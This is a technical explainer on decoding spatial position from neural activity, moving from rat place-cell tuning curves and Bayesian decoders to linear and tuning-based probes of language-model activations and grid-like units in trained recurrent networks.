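# Probing neural network activations for structured variables such as spatial position

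## What is a tuning curve, and how is position read from a population of cells?

Probing means recording the internal activity of an artificial neural network and testing whether a simple model can recover some property of the input from it. The property may be a category, such as the language of a sentence, or a structured variable, whose values have an order or a distance between them, such as a position on a map, a date, a count or an angle. Neuroscientists worked with structured variables first. They have known since the 1970s that some cells in a rat's brain respond to where the rat is, and by the 1990s they could reconstruct a rat's path from a few dozen such cells. They described how each cell's activity varies with position, then found the position that best explained the activity at a given moment. Researchers can apply the same two steps to a language model or a simulated navigator,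 though some of the assumptions have to change.

### Place cells and tuning curves

O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971), in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, first reported cells that respond to location. They recorded from 76 cells in and around the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that matters for memory and navigation, in 23 rats on a platform of 24 by 36 centimetres. Eight of the cells fired solely or mainly when the rat was in one part of the platform and faced one way. This was weak evidence for a map in the brain, partly because the clearest of the eight cells fired only when a hand was also holding the rat still, and they called it preliminary. Later recordings confirmed the finding, and in 2014 O'Keefe shared a Nobel Prize for it. Neuroscientists now call such a cell a place cell, and the region where it fires its place field.

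A tuning curve is the average response of a cell as a function of the variable. Zhang, Ginzburg and colleagues (1998), in *Interpreting Neuronal Population Activity by Reconstruction*, measured such curves in two rats running on narrow tracks. They laid a fine grid over the floor. For each grid square $x$ they counted the spikes (single electrical pulses) that cell $i$ fired while the rat was there, $S_i(x)$, and divided by the time the rat spent there, $T(x)$:

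$$f_i(x) = \frac{S_i(x)}{T(x)}$$

They then divided the cell's spike count at each location by the time the rat spent there, and smoothed the result slightly. Without the division, a cell would seem to prefer whichever corner the rat stopped in to eat. The result is a curve for a one-dimensional variable, and for position on a floor it is a map that peaks at the place field.

Zhang and colleagues took the hills as they found them. Theorists usually give them a formula, and Wu, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Neural Population Geometry Benefits Computation*, use the common one, a Gaussian bump:

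$$f_i(x) = f_{\max}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - c_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the centre of the place field, $\sigma_i$ its width and $f_{\max}$ the peak rate. Using one bump per cell is a simplification that suits small, simple rooms, but in large rooms a place cell often has several fields.

The activity of a single cell gives little information about position. If the cell is silent, the rat may be anywhere outside the cell's field, and if it fires at half its peak rate, the rat may be anywhere on a ring around the field's centre. A population code reduces this ambiguity by representing the variable with many cells whose preferences differ but overlap, and even a small population can be enough. Pouget, Dayan and Zemel (2003), in *Inference and Computation with Population Codes*, describe four neurons in the cricket that respond to the direction of an air current, such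 as one caused by an approaching predator. Their preferred directions are about 90 degrees apart, and their noisy responses together determine the wind's direction to within a few degrees.

### Encoding and decoding

An encoding model predicts neural activity from a variable, such as how much each cell will fire when the rat is at $x$. A set of tuning curves, together with a model of the noise, is an encoding model. A decoding model predicts the variable from the activity. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, argue that the two support conclusions of different strength. An encoding model makes predictions about the whole pattern of responses, and any part of those predictions can be wrong. A successful decoder shows only that the information is present somewhere in the activity, in a form that this decoder can use.

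The standard neuroscience method for reading position uses both. It fits an encoding model, then inverts it with Bayes' rule.

Inversion needs a model of the noise, because a cell does not fire the same number of spikes each time the rat crosses the same spot. The usual choice is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen at random around a given average rate, with a variance equal to the mean. Over a window of $\tau$ seconds with the rat at $x$, the probability that cell $i$ fires $n_i$ spikes is

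$$P(n_i \mid x) = \frac{(\tau f_i(x))^{n_i}}{n_i!}\,e^{-\tau f_i(x)}$$

If the cells vary independently of one another once the position is fixed, these probabilities multiply. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each position after one has seen the spike counts $n = (n_1, \dots, n_N)$:

$$P(x \mid n) = C\,P(x)\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x)^{n_i}\right]\exp\left(-\tau\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x)\right)$$

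The prior $P(x)$ is how often the rat visits $x$, and the constant $C$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The product rewards positions where the active cells usually fire. The exponential penalises positions where the population as a whole should have fired more than it did, so silence counts as evidence too. (Where the fields tile the room evenly, the total expected rate is nearly the same everywhere and this last factor drops out.)

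For example, suppose the rat can only be at the left or right end of a track, with equal prior probability. Cell A fires 10 spikes a second at the left end and 1 at the right, while cell B fires 2 at the left and 8 at the right. In half a second, A fires three times and B fires once. The score is $10^3 \times 2 \times e^{-6} \approx 4.96$ for the left end and $1^3 \times 8 \times e^{-4.5} \approx 0.09$ for the right, so the posterior probability of the left end is about 98%. A real decoder does the same calculation for every square of the grid.

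Decoding gives a posterior probability distribution over positions. Zhang and colleagues took its peak as their estimate, while Wu and colleagues used its mean, which minimises the expected squared error. The full distribution is worth keeping in either case, because a broad posterior means that the activity leaves the position uncertain, and one with two peaks means that the activity fits two places about equally well.

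The method has changed little since the 1990s. *Intrinsic cellular persistent firing sustains hippocampal spatial representations during working memory* uses it in mice, with 1.7-centimetre squares, 200-millisecond windows and a uniform prior. The paper also sets a minimum rate of one millionth of a spike per second throughout every firing-rate map. Without that minimum, one stray spike from a cell whose measured rate at $x$ is zero would rule out $x$, whatever the other cells did.

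Neither the Poisson assumption nor the independence assumption is strictly true. Zhang and colleagues found that place cells fire in bursts more often than a Poisson process would. Most pairs of cells did look independent, but largely because their fields did not overlap and they seldom fired together. Where cells do vary together, the formula can count the same evidence twice, making the posterior too narrow. Zhang and colleagues still judged the model adequate for reconstructing position, and the size of their reconstruction errors supports that judgment.

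### The population vector

An older and simpler method skips the probabilities. The population vector gives each cell a single preferred position $c_i$ and averages these, weighted by activity:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\sum_i n_i c_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

The population vector method averages the cells' preferred positions, giving more weight to cells that fire more. For the cricket, this works nearly as well as any other method. It is the correct Bayesian answer when the fields are Gaussian bumps of equal width and height, spread evenly over the space. On a maze it can be badly wrong, because if two cells with fields on opposite sides of a loop are both active, the average lands in the middle of the loop, where the rat has never been. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the population vector was the least accurate method, with a mean error of about 31 centimetres for one rat and 20 for the other.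 The Bayesian method reduced this to about 19 and 6 centimetres, and to about 7 and 4 with an added constraint that the rat cannot jump far from one moment to the next. Much of the improvement for the first rat therefore came from the constraint on movement rather than from the cells' activity.

### From cells to units

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units. For a given input each unit produces a number, its activation, and the activations of one layer form a vector. A unit is the counterpart of a recorded cell, and one can average its activation at each position just as one averages a firing rate. Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues, in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, carry the analogy straight over. Their simulated navigator has output units whose activations cannot be negative. They compute each unit's centre as the average of the locations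 on a path, weighted by the unit's activity there, and then estimate the current location as the average of the centres, weighted by current activity. This is the population vector again. (Whether trained networks come to contain place-like units, or the grid cells that fire at regularly spaced points, is a matter for experiment.)

Most language models are transformers, and it is less obvious what to record from them. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token that is updated at every layer, called the residual stream. McCormick (2025) likens it to an assembly line in which each component reads from the stream and adds something back. Since every component adds to the same vector, the model need not store latitude in a dedicated coordinate. It may instead represent latitude along a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination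 of many coordinates.

One tool for finding such directions is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a sparse feature, and its strength can have a tuning curve, just as a unit's activation can.

Several assumptions that hold for cells do not hold for units in a neural network. A spike count is a non-negative whole number, but an activation in the residual stream can be −0.37, which has zero probability under a Poisson distribution. The same problem arises in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), which measures tuning in models of the mouse visual cortex. The models' encoders end in 108 signed features, so the paper has to replace the usual measures of tuning with signed variants.

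The noise also has a different source. Apart from rounding, a network with fixed weights produces the same activations every time it is given the same input, so there is no random firing to average away. Activations still scatter around a tuning curve because inputs that share a position differ in other ways. For example, Lyon and Turin are at nearly the same latitude, but a language model's activations also depend on their countries, their football clubs and the sentence in which the name occurs.

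Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, saw this in Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They ran the names of tens of thousands of places and dated items through the models. The directions of greatest variation in the activations grouped the names by type, such as city or natural landmark. Putting ten random tokens in front of a name made its location harder to recover. This kind of variation is not Poisson, and many units share it, so the independence assumption is much less plausible for a layer of units than for 25 place cells with separate fields. Fitting tuning curves to a network therefore requires a different noise model.

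### The linear probe

Most work on networks avoids the question by decoding directly. A linear probe predicts the variable as a weighted sum of activations and has no model of how the activations arise. Gurnee and Tegmark's is typical. They record the residual stream at the last token of each name, which gives a matrix $A$ with one row per name and one column per unit, and put the true coordinates in a matrix $Y$. The probe is the weight matrix $W$ that minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

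$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \lVert Y - AW\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

This is ridge regression. The penalty is there because the Llama-2 models have between 4,096 and 8,192 units in the residual stream, and a probe with that many weights per coordinate can memorise a good part of its training data. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks the weights and makes memorising harder. Gurnee and Tegmark choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, fitting the probe on part of the training data and checking it on the rest.

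For the same reason, a score on the training data would be of little use. Kriegeskorte and Douglas insist on independent test data, and distinguish testing on new recordings of the same stimuli from the harder test on new stimuli. Only the harder test is possible with an artificial network, because recording the same input twice gives identical activations.

The usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

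$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j (y_j - \hat{y}_j)^2}{\sum_j (y_j - \bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average $\bar{y}$ of the test values scores 0. A probe can score below 0 on held-out data if its predictions are worse than that average. On the largest Llama-2 model, Gurnee and Tegmark report 0.911 for places around the world and 0.359 for places in New York City, many of them obscure. A more flexible nonlinear probe raised the world score only to 0.926, which is why they describe the representation as linear.

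High values of $R^2$ can make a probe seem somewhat more accurate than it is. At 0.911, the typical error is the square root of 0.089, or about 30%, of the standard deviation of the data. If the longitudes in a dataset had a standard deviation of 70 degrees, the typical error would be about 21 degrees, slightly more than the difference in longitude between Paris and Warsaw. A high score shows that the coordinates are recoverable, but Gurnee and Tegmark caution that it does not show that the model uses them.

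A linear probe is similar to a population vector. Both assign a fixed vector to each unit and sum these vectors in proportion to activity. The population vector uses each unit's preferred position as its vector, while the probe uses vectors fitted to minimize error. Zhang and colleagues point out that fitting the vectors doesn't remove the problem with averages. Suppose a linear probe places both Paris, France and Paris, Texas correctly, and an ambiguous sentence produces an activation vector halfway between those for the two cities. The probe will then output a point in the Atlantic, whereas a posterior over positions can have two peaks, one in each country.

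## How is a tuning-based probe fitted to a network and turned into an estimate of position?

A tuning-based probe can give the two-peaked answer that a linear probe cannot, because it starts from a model of how activations depend on position and then inverts that model. It follows the same steps as the place-cell decoder but assumes Gaussian noise instead of Poisson spike counts. Brain-imaging researchers had already made this change because a scanner measures a continuous response from each voxel, a small block of tissue. *Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution* fits tuning curves with Gaussian noise to voxels and computes a posterior over the direction of motion a person sees. *Probabilistic working memory representations in human cortex guide behavior* applies the same decoder to directions people hold in memory. Transformer activations are also continuous,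 so this decoder is a better template for a transformer than the one for spikes.

### Collecting the activations

The analyst runs $M$ inputs with known positions $x_1, \dots, x_M$ through the network and records one activation vector $a_m$ for each, from a chosen layer and, in a language model, a chosen token. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) probes two language models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B, on the names of places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark released. Pythia splits 97% of the names into several tokens, with a median of three, so at the embedding layer, before any information has moved between tokens, the last token carries only a fragment of the name. The paper picks its main layer for places (layer 24 in both models) by validation within the training data, which avoids the inflated test score that would result from picking the layer that scores best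 on the test data.

Inputs that share a position should vary in everything else, so that the analyst can measure the scatter around the tuning curves. If each latitude occurs with only one city, the analyst cannot separate the effect of the latitude from the effect of the city.

### Fitting the curves

The simplest approach is to average activity in position bins and smooth the result, as with place cells, and *BrainPilot* (2026), which sets position decoding as a task for automated research agents, still prescribes it. Averages are unreliable in bins with few visits. *Testing for context-dependent changes in neural encoding in naturalistic experiments* (2022) deals with this by adding a prior to the estimate for cell $i$ in bin $j$:

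$$\lambda_{ij} = \frac{\lambda_0 n_0 + \sum_t \mathbb{1}[Y_t = j]\,X_t^i}{n_0 + \sum_t \mathbb{1}[Y_t = j]}$$

Here $X_t^i$ is the cell's spike count at time $t$ and $Y_t$ is the animal's bin. The prior acts as if the animal had spent $n_0$ extra moments in every bin while the cell fired at a typical rate $\lambda_0$. If $n_0$ is 10, the estimate for a bin with two real visits stays close to $\lambda_0$, while the prior barely changes the estimate for a bin with a thousand visits. The same formula works for activations, with the unit's overall mean as $\lambda_0$.

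Basis functions are an alternative to bins. They are a fixed set of simple curves $g_1, \dots, g_K$, and each unit's tuning curve is a weighted sum of them:

$$f_i(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_{ki}\,g_k(x)$$

One of the $g_k$ can be a constant, which sets the unit's baseline. The others should match the shape of the variable. On a plane the usual choice is a grid of Gaussian bumps, and on a circle it is a ring of von Mises bumps, which are the circular counterpart:

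$$g_k(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - c_k\rVert^2}{2s^2}\right), \qquad g_k(\theta) = \exp\big(\kappa\,[\cos(\theta - \varphi_k) - 1]\big)$$

Splines, which are short polynomial pieces joined smoothly at chosen points, are convenient for a variable on a line, such as a date. The analyst can place the points closer together in centuries with more data. For locations on the globe, Gaussian bumps on a flat map would treat the two halves of Fiji as being at opposite ends of the world, because the country lies on both sides of the 180-degree meridian.

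The motion study uses eight bumps of the form $\max(0, \cos(\theta - \varphi_k))^5$, which are 45 degrees apart and each about 59 degrees wide at half height. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* uses eight similar bumps for the orientation of a line, squeezed into 180 degrees because a line turned halfway round looks the same. Eight such bumps cannot describe a feature 10 degrees wide. Narrower bumps could, but they would also fit more of the noise, so the analyst chooses their number and width by cross-validation. (One can also learn the functions from the data. And the basis limits which curves can come out at all, which is a known difficulty with the inverted encoding model, a related method in brain imaging.)

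Let $G$ be the matrix with one row per input and one column per basis function, and $A$ the matrix with one row per input and one column per unit. Ridge regression then gives every unit's weights at once:

$$\hat{B} = (G^\top G + \lambda I)^{-1} G^\top A$$

This equation swaps the two sides of the linear probe's equation, so it predicts activations from position. Because the weights can be negative, a unit's curve can have troughs as well as peaks.

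### Estimating the noise

The residual $e_m = a_m - f(x_m)$ is the part of an activation vector that position does not explain. Its covariance describes how much each unit scatters and which units scatter together:

$$\hat{\Sigma} = \frac{1}{M-K}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e_m e_m^\top$$

The covariance matrix is the hardest quantity to estimate. For a layer of 4,096 units, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. The next step requires its inverse, which doesn't exist when there are fewer inputs than units. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) ran into this problem with BERT, an early text transformer from Google. They solved it with a prior on the covariance, which keeps the estimate invertible when examples are scarce. Another solution is to first reduce the activations to a few hundred principal components, the directions along which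 they vary most.

A third remedy is to assume a simple structure. The model in the tilt-illusion paper amounts to

$$\Sigma = \rho\,\tau\tau^\top + (1-\rho)\,\mathrm{diag}(\tau^2) + \sigma^2 B^\top B$$

where $\tau_i$ is the private noise level of unit $i$, $\rho$ is one correlation shared by all pairs, and the last term gives common noise to units with similar tuning. For 4,096 units this takes 4,098 numbers instead of 8.4 million.

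The simplest option is to keep only the diagonal of the noise covariance matrix, which treats the units as independent. The simulations in *Modeling correlated noise is necessary to decode uncertainty* (2017) suggest that this reduces accuracy. In the example shown there, a decoder whose noise correlations followed the tuning gave nearly the true posterior, while decoders that ignored correlations or gave them an arbitrary form were much less accurate. Those simulations concern voxels, and the residuals of a transformer may have a different structure, but assuming independence is no safer there.

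### From log-likelihood to posterior

Given a new activation vector $a$, the probe computes a log-likelihood at each point of a grid of positions:

$$\ell(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(a - f(x))^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - f(x)) + \text{const}$$

If the units are independent, this is the sum of the squared misfits, each divided by twice the unit's noise variance, with a minus sign. Bayes' rule turns the log-likelihoods into a posterior:

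$$p(x_j \mid a) = \frac{p(x_j)\,e^{\ell(x_j)}}{\sum_k p(x_k)\,e^{\ell(x_k)}}$$

The constant cancels. Wu and colleagues use a uniform prior, while *Multiscale relevance and informative encoding in neuronal spike trains* (2018) estimates the prior from the rat's own movements, on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. For place names, the choice of prior could matter a good deal, because a prior taken from a list of cities, which has many entries in Europe and few in the Sahara, will pull doubtful names towards Europe.

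If the variable is an angle, the posterior mean has to be a circular mean, because the ordinary average of 350 degrees and 10 degrees is 180 degrees rather than 0.

Multiplying out the log-likelihood shows how the probe relates to linear probes:

$$\ell(x) = a^\top \Sigma^{-1} f(x) - \tfrac{1}{2} f(x)^\top \Sigma^{-1} f(x) + \text{const}$$

The first term is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights $\Sigma^{-1}f(x)$ that depend on $x$. A tuning-based probe with a single covariance is therefore a set of linear probes, one for each position on the grid, whose scores are compared. The second term lowers the score of positions where larger activations are predicted, much as the total expected rate does in the formula for spikes. Some decoders omit the second term. *On Path Integration of Grid Cells* (2020) reads position from a model of grid cells by taking the inner product of the response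 with a learned vector for each candidate place and choosing the largest. If those vectors are the predicted activations and the noise is equal and independent across units, omitting the second term is exact only if the vectors all have the same length.

### An example with three units

Suppose a layer has three units with Gaussian tuning curves of height 1 and width 20, centred at positions 20, 50 and 80. The noise is independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the observed activations are (0.60, 0.90, 0.10).

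| Position | Unit centred at 20 | Unit centred at 50 | Unit centred at 80 | Log-likelihood without constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.04 | −8.5 |
| 40 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.14 | −0.1 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.32 | −6.8 |

At position 30 the misfits are −0.28, 0.29 and 0.06. Their squares add up to 0.169, and dividing by $2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.02$ gives 8.5. At position 40 the predicted activations almost exactly match the observed ones. If these were the only three positions and they were equally likely beforehand, position 40 would have a posterior probability of 99.9%. On a finer grid the posterior has a single peak near 40 and a standard deviation of about 2.5.

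Now suppose a different context adds 0.3 to every unit, so that the activations are (0.90, 1.20, 0.40). The best position is still close to 41, because a real move to the right would lower the first unit and raise the other two, rather than raise all three. However, the log-likelihood at the best position falls to about −12.8. If the model were right, a misfit this large would occur about three times in a million.

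The posterior does not show this, because normalising only compares positions with one another. Position 41 still fits far better than the others, so the posterior again has one narrow peak, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. An analyst who looks only at the posterior would conclude that the estimate was as certain as before. The analyst can detect the problem by also reporting the best log-likelihood and comparing it with the values that held-out data normally produce.

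Whether the shift counts as a misfit depends on the training data. If the analyst had sampled contexts in which all three units rose and fell together with a standard deviation of 0.3, the covariance would have included that shared variation. The best position for the same activations would then be near 40, with an unremarkable score of about −0.5.

### Scoring on held-out data

*BrainPilot* prescribes two-fold cross-validation and a comparison with shuffled data, which shows how well the decoder performs when activity is unrelated to position. For plots, it similarly sorts cells by their preferred position on odd-numbered runs and shows their activity on even-numbered runs, because using the same runs for both would make even random cells form a tidy diagonal.

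A probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. Torroba Hennigen and her colleagues got slightly over 65% accuracy with their probe on Latin grammar, but always guessing the most common answer also scores 65%. They therefore preferred a score in bits, which also works for position. One averages $\log_2 p(x_{\text{true}} \mid a)$ over the held-out inputs and adds the entropy of the positions. The result estimates a lower bound on the information that the activations carry about position. For example, 100 equally likely squares have an entropy of 6.6 bits, so if the average is −2 bits, the estimated lower bound is 4.6 bits.

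This score penalizes confident errors, which an average distance in kilometres may hide. The analyst can also check calibration. The smallest region that holds 90% of the posterior should contain the true position about 90% of the time. If it does so only half the time, the analyst has probably underestimated the noise or ignored its correlations.

### What the procedure assumes

The estimate is only as good as the assumptions behind it, and each of these is open to test in a real network:

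- Nearby positions produce similar activations. If a network's activations jump at a national border, a basis of broad bumps will blur the jump.
- Each unit has a single peak. The regression itself does not need this, since a weighted sum of bumps can have several peaks or none, but the simple Gaussian formula does, and so does any talk of a unit's preferred position. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports place-cell-like features for position in a document in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) finds a mixture for the depth of nested brackets, with some sparse features peaking at one depth and another that simply rises.
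- The noise is Gaussian, with the same covariance at every position. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues plotted dimensions of word embeddings that plainly were not Gaussian, and *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) names this as a major limitation of their probe.
- The curves are the same in every context. The shift of 0.3 in the example breaks this assumption.
- The training inputs cover the positions evenly. Where there are no inputs, the data say nothing about the curves, and the penalty in the regression pulls the weights of the local bumps towards zero.

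### Comparison with ridge regression on coordinates

With these three units, a ridge probe can confuse positions that the tuning-based probe separates, because it computes only one weighted sum per coordinate. Suppose the training positions are spread evenly from 0 to 100. By symmetry, the ridge probe gives the middle unit no weight and uses only the difference between the outer two. The first unit's activity is about 0.6 higher than the third's at both position 0 and position 37, so the ridge probe returns the same estimate for both. The tuning-based probe separates them easily because the middle unit's predicted activity is 0.04 at position 0 and 0.81 at position 37.

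The example favors the tuning-based probe. With many overlapping units, a weighted sum of bumps can closely follow a straight line, so the ridge probe may do just as well. The ridge probe also loses little accuracy where activations rise or fall steadily with position. Even in these cases, it gives a single number without a posterior.

Some probes lie between the two. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) compares three kinds of probe for predicting essay writers' language proficiency, an ordered variable: a linear regression, a small neural network that can map a curved representation onto a line, and a classifier. The classifier gives a probability for each level and doesn't require neighbouring levels to have similar activations. A similar classifier over map squares would produce a distribution over positions without tuning curves, but it would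 have to learn each square separately.

The two methods also need different amounts of data. In a layer of 4,096 units, a ridge probe fits 4,096 weights per coordinate, and the penalty keeps the problem solvable even when there are fewer inputs than weights. A tuning-based probe with a 10-by-10 grid of bumps fits only 100 weights per unit, and a few hundred well-spread inputs may be enough for rough curves. A third dimension raises this to 1,000 weights per unit, whereas the ridge probe just needs one more set of 4,096. The covariance is where the tuning-based probe becomes expensive, and with a few thousand inputs it will usually need one of the remedies above. (These counts are a rough guide, since the noise level matters as well.)

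Ridge regression deals with correlated noise without estimating it separately. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give the example of two voxels, one carrying signal plus noise and the other carrying only the same noise. A linear decoder gives the second voxel a large negative weight to cancel the noise in the first. This improves the prediction, but it makes the weights a poor guide to which voxels respond to the variable. Tuning curves show directly which units respond, because each curve describes how a single unit's activation varies with position.

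The number of units can also distort comparisons of ridge scores between networks, or between layers of different sizes. *World Properties without World Models* notes that $R^2$ grows with the number of features, so it also compares its language models with simple word vectors after reducing each to 300 principal components.

### Close relatives on transformers

No published paper appears to have run the whole procedure on a transformer, from fitting smooth tuning curves to computing a posterior over position, but the published work uses closely related methods.

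Torroba Hennigen and colleagues use the method closest to a tuning-based probe. For each value $v$ of a grammatical property, such as past or present tense, they fit a Gaussian with its own mean $\mu_v$ and covariance $\Sigma_v$ to the activations of BERT's last layer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each value, and they score the result on held-out words in 36 languages. Their probe doesn't relate the mean of one value to the mean of the next, which is reasonable for tenses but would discard the information in the order of latitudes. A tuning-based probe would replace the separate means with one smooth curve.

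They chose Gaussians because the model for any subset of units can be found by deleting the other units' rows and columns from the mean and covariance. This also works for position. A single fit can therefore test thousands of subsets, whereas they estimated that selecting 50 of BERT's 768 units with an ordinary trained probe would take about 38,400 training runs. They found that about 35 units were enough to capture most of the information about a grammatical property. The same search could show whether position is concentrated in a few units or spread over the whole layer.

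In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. They trained a classifier on the residual stream to recover an ordered variable, the distribution's mean, which ranged from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. Accuracy on held-out data rose from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last, compared with about 0.11 for guessing. The classifier has one weight vector for each mean. The tuning-based probe has the same form when multiplied out, but its weights come from tuning curves instead of training.

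Nothing forced those weight vectors to be related, but they changed smoothly with the mean. Sarfati and colleagues could estimate the vector for 350 from those for 300 and 400 without retraining, which gives some support for fitting smooth curves. They also found that a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 worked on nearby pairs but did worse on more distant ones, so no single direction worked across the whole range. A tuning-based probe allows for this because its weights $\Sigma^{-1}f(x)$ change direction as the curve $f(x)$ bends.

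All of these probes give the analyst's uncertainty about the variable, which is different from any uncertainty that the network itself represents. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, studied the network's own uncertainty in small networks trained on tasks such as combining two noisy cues about one quantity. The inputs were simulated neurons with Gaussian tuning curves, so the correct posterior was known exactly, and they trained probes to reproduce it from the hidden layer in about 210 bins. They argue that a probe's success proves little, because the raw inputs also contain everything needed to compute the posterior, so a hidden layer that merely copied them would pass. When they also required the hidden layer to discard irrelevant details of the input, their networks failed. A narrow posterior over cities therefore means that the activations identify the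 city well, but it doesn't show whether the language model itself represents any uncertainty about the city.

### The encoding probe

The first half of the procedure is useful by itself. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, stop at the encoding model and use it to ask how much of a layer's activity each property explains. They describe the input with several blocks of named features, such as the speaker's identity, the sounds, the words and the syntax, and fit a ridge regression from all of the blocks to the activations. They then remove one block $F$, refit, and measure how much the unexplained share of the variance grows on held-out data:

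$$\Delta_F = \mathrm{UV}(\text{all} \setminus F) - \mathrm{UV}(\text{all}), \qquad \mathrm{UV} = 1 - R^2$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of variance explained in the activations, not in the decoded variable. If two properties are correlated, $\Delta_F$ includes only the variance that a block explains and the other blocks cannot.

The results differ from those of decoding, because a property can be easy to decode while accounting for a negligible part of the activity. In wav2vec2, a speech transformer, a linear decoding probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy at its best layer and the speech sound with 70.3% (both averaged over classes). Yet removing the sounds from the encoding probe worsened its fit more than removing the speaker did, at every layer. In the top layers of a version trained further to identify speakers, removing the speaker left almost all of the variance unexplained,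 while removing the sounds made hardly any difference, although a decoding probe could still recover the sounds from those layers well above chance.

In BERT, words contributed more than syntax, but removing syntax increased the error even when the words remained. Shen and colleagues conclude that syntax can be decoded not just as a by-product of word identity. The method is correlational, as they acknowledge, so it cannot show that the network uses word information or syntax.

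For position, the natural version would put the bumps $g_k(x)$ in one block and rival explanations, such as the country, the type of place and the words in the name, in others. The bumps would matter because a ridge regression on a plain number can give each unit only a straight-line tuning curve. Shen and colleagues enter numerical features such as a word's place in the sentence as plain numbers, so a unit that peaks in the middle of the sentence would look almost untuned.

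The size of a block affects its measured contribution. When Shen and colleagues cut their 100-number description of each word to 25 numbers, its contribution fell to about 57% of the original, and with 10 numbers it fell to 29%. If an analyst describes position with 100 bumps and the country with a handful of columns, position could look more important just because it has more columns. Comparing the same block across layers or networks is therefore safer than comparing different blocks.

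## Do single units in trained networks have smooth, place-like tuning?

The three units in the worked example each had a smooth tuning curve with a single peak. Researchers have found units like these in a few trained networks, mostly where the training target or the wiring already favoured them. Networks trained to track position more often develop units whose tuning forms grids, bands or irregular patches. A search through one language model found no unit that marked the same place in every prompt format. It is also unclear whether searching unit by unit makes sense in language models, because the coordinates of a residual stream are partly arbitrary.

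### Recurrent networks trained to track position

An animal in the dark can track its position by adding up its own movements, which neuroscientists call path integration. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a recurrent network of 100 units to do this. In a recurrent network, the units' activations at one moment feed back into the units at the next. At each step the network received a simulated animal's speed and direction and had to output the animal's x and y coordinates, each as a weighted sum of the units' activations. Cueva and Wei then plotted each unit's average activation at every location, much as Zhang and colleagues did for rats.

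The units' spatial maps were sorted by inspection. Some units were active at several spots arranged in a lattice, like grid cells. Others had parallel bands across the arena, and many were active along one wall. Most of the rest had stable but irregular maps, with one large patch or several scattered ones. A single compact bump was not among the main types. Nearby positions produced similar activations, as expected in a network whose activations change only gradually from step to step. Many units also responded to direction or speed, which a probe for position alone would treat as noise.

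The network's lattices were rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal arenas, whereas a rat's grid cells usually form a triangular lattice even in a square box. The network's lattices appeared only when Cueva and Wei added noise to the units, penalised large activations, and set the speed to zero for much of the time so that the network had to hold a position in memory.

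Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how far results of this kind depend on design choices. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, varying the type of recurrent network, the activation function, the optimiser and the way the target encoded position. Most networks learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grid-like units, even though the criterion was lenient. A network counted as grid-like if even one unit passed a threshold on the grid score, which measures how well a map matches itself after being rotated by 60 degrees. A map with triangular symmetry but no repeating pattern can also score highly.

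Whether grid cells appeared depended on how the target position was encoded. Schaeffer and colleagues found none in networks trained to output Cartesian coordinates, polar coordinates or the activity of simulated place cells with Gaussian fields. Grids appeared only when each simulated place cell had a central bump surrounded by a ring of inhibition, and only for a narrow range of widths and heights. Real place cells have no such ring. Their fields also vary in width, and a single cell often has several. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated cells this variety, the networks still tracked position accurately, but the grids disappeared.

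The spatial frequencies in the target explain why the ring matters. During training, patterns of activity across the arena grow at different rates, and a pattern of frequency $k$ grows faster if the targets vary strongly at that frequency. Suppose the targets are evenly spaced copies of a bump with height $\alpha_E$ and width $\sigma_E$, minus a surround with height $\alpha_I$ and width $\sigma_I$. In two dimensions, their strength at frequency $k$ is the square of

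$$\tilde p(k) \propto \alpha_E\sigma_E^2\,e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - \alpha_I\sigma_I^2\,e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}$$

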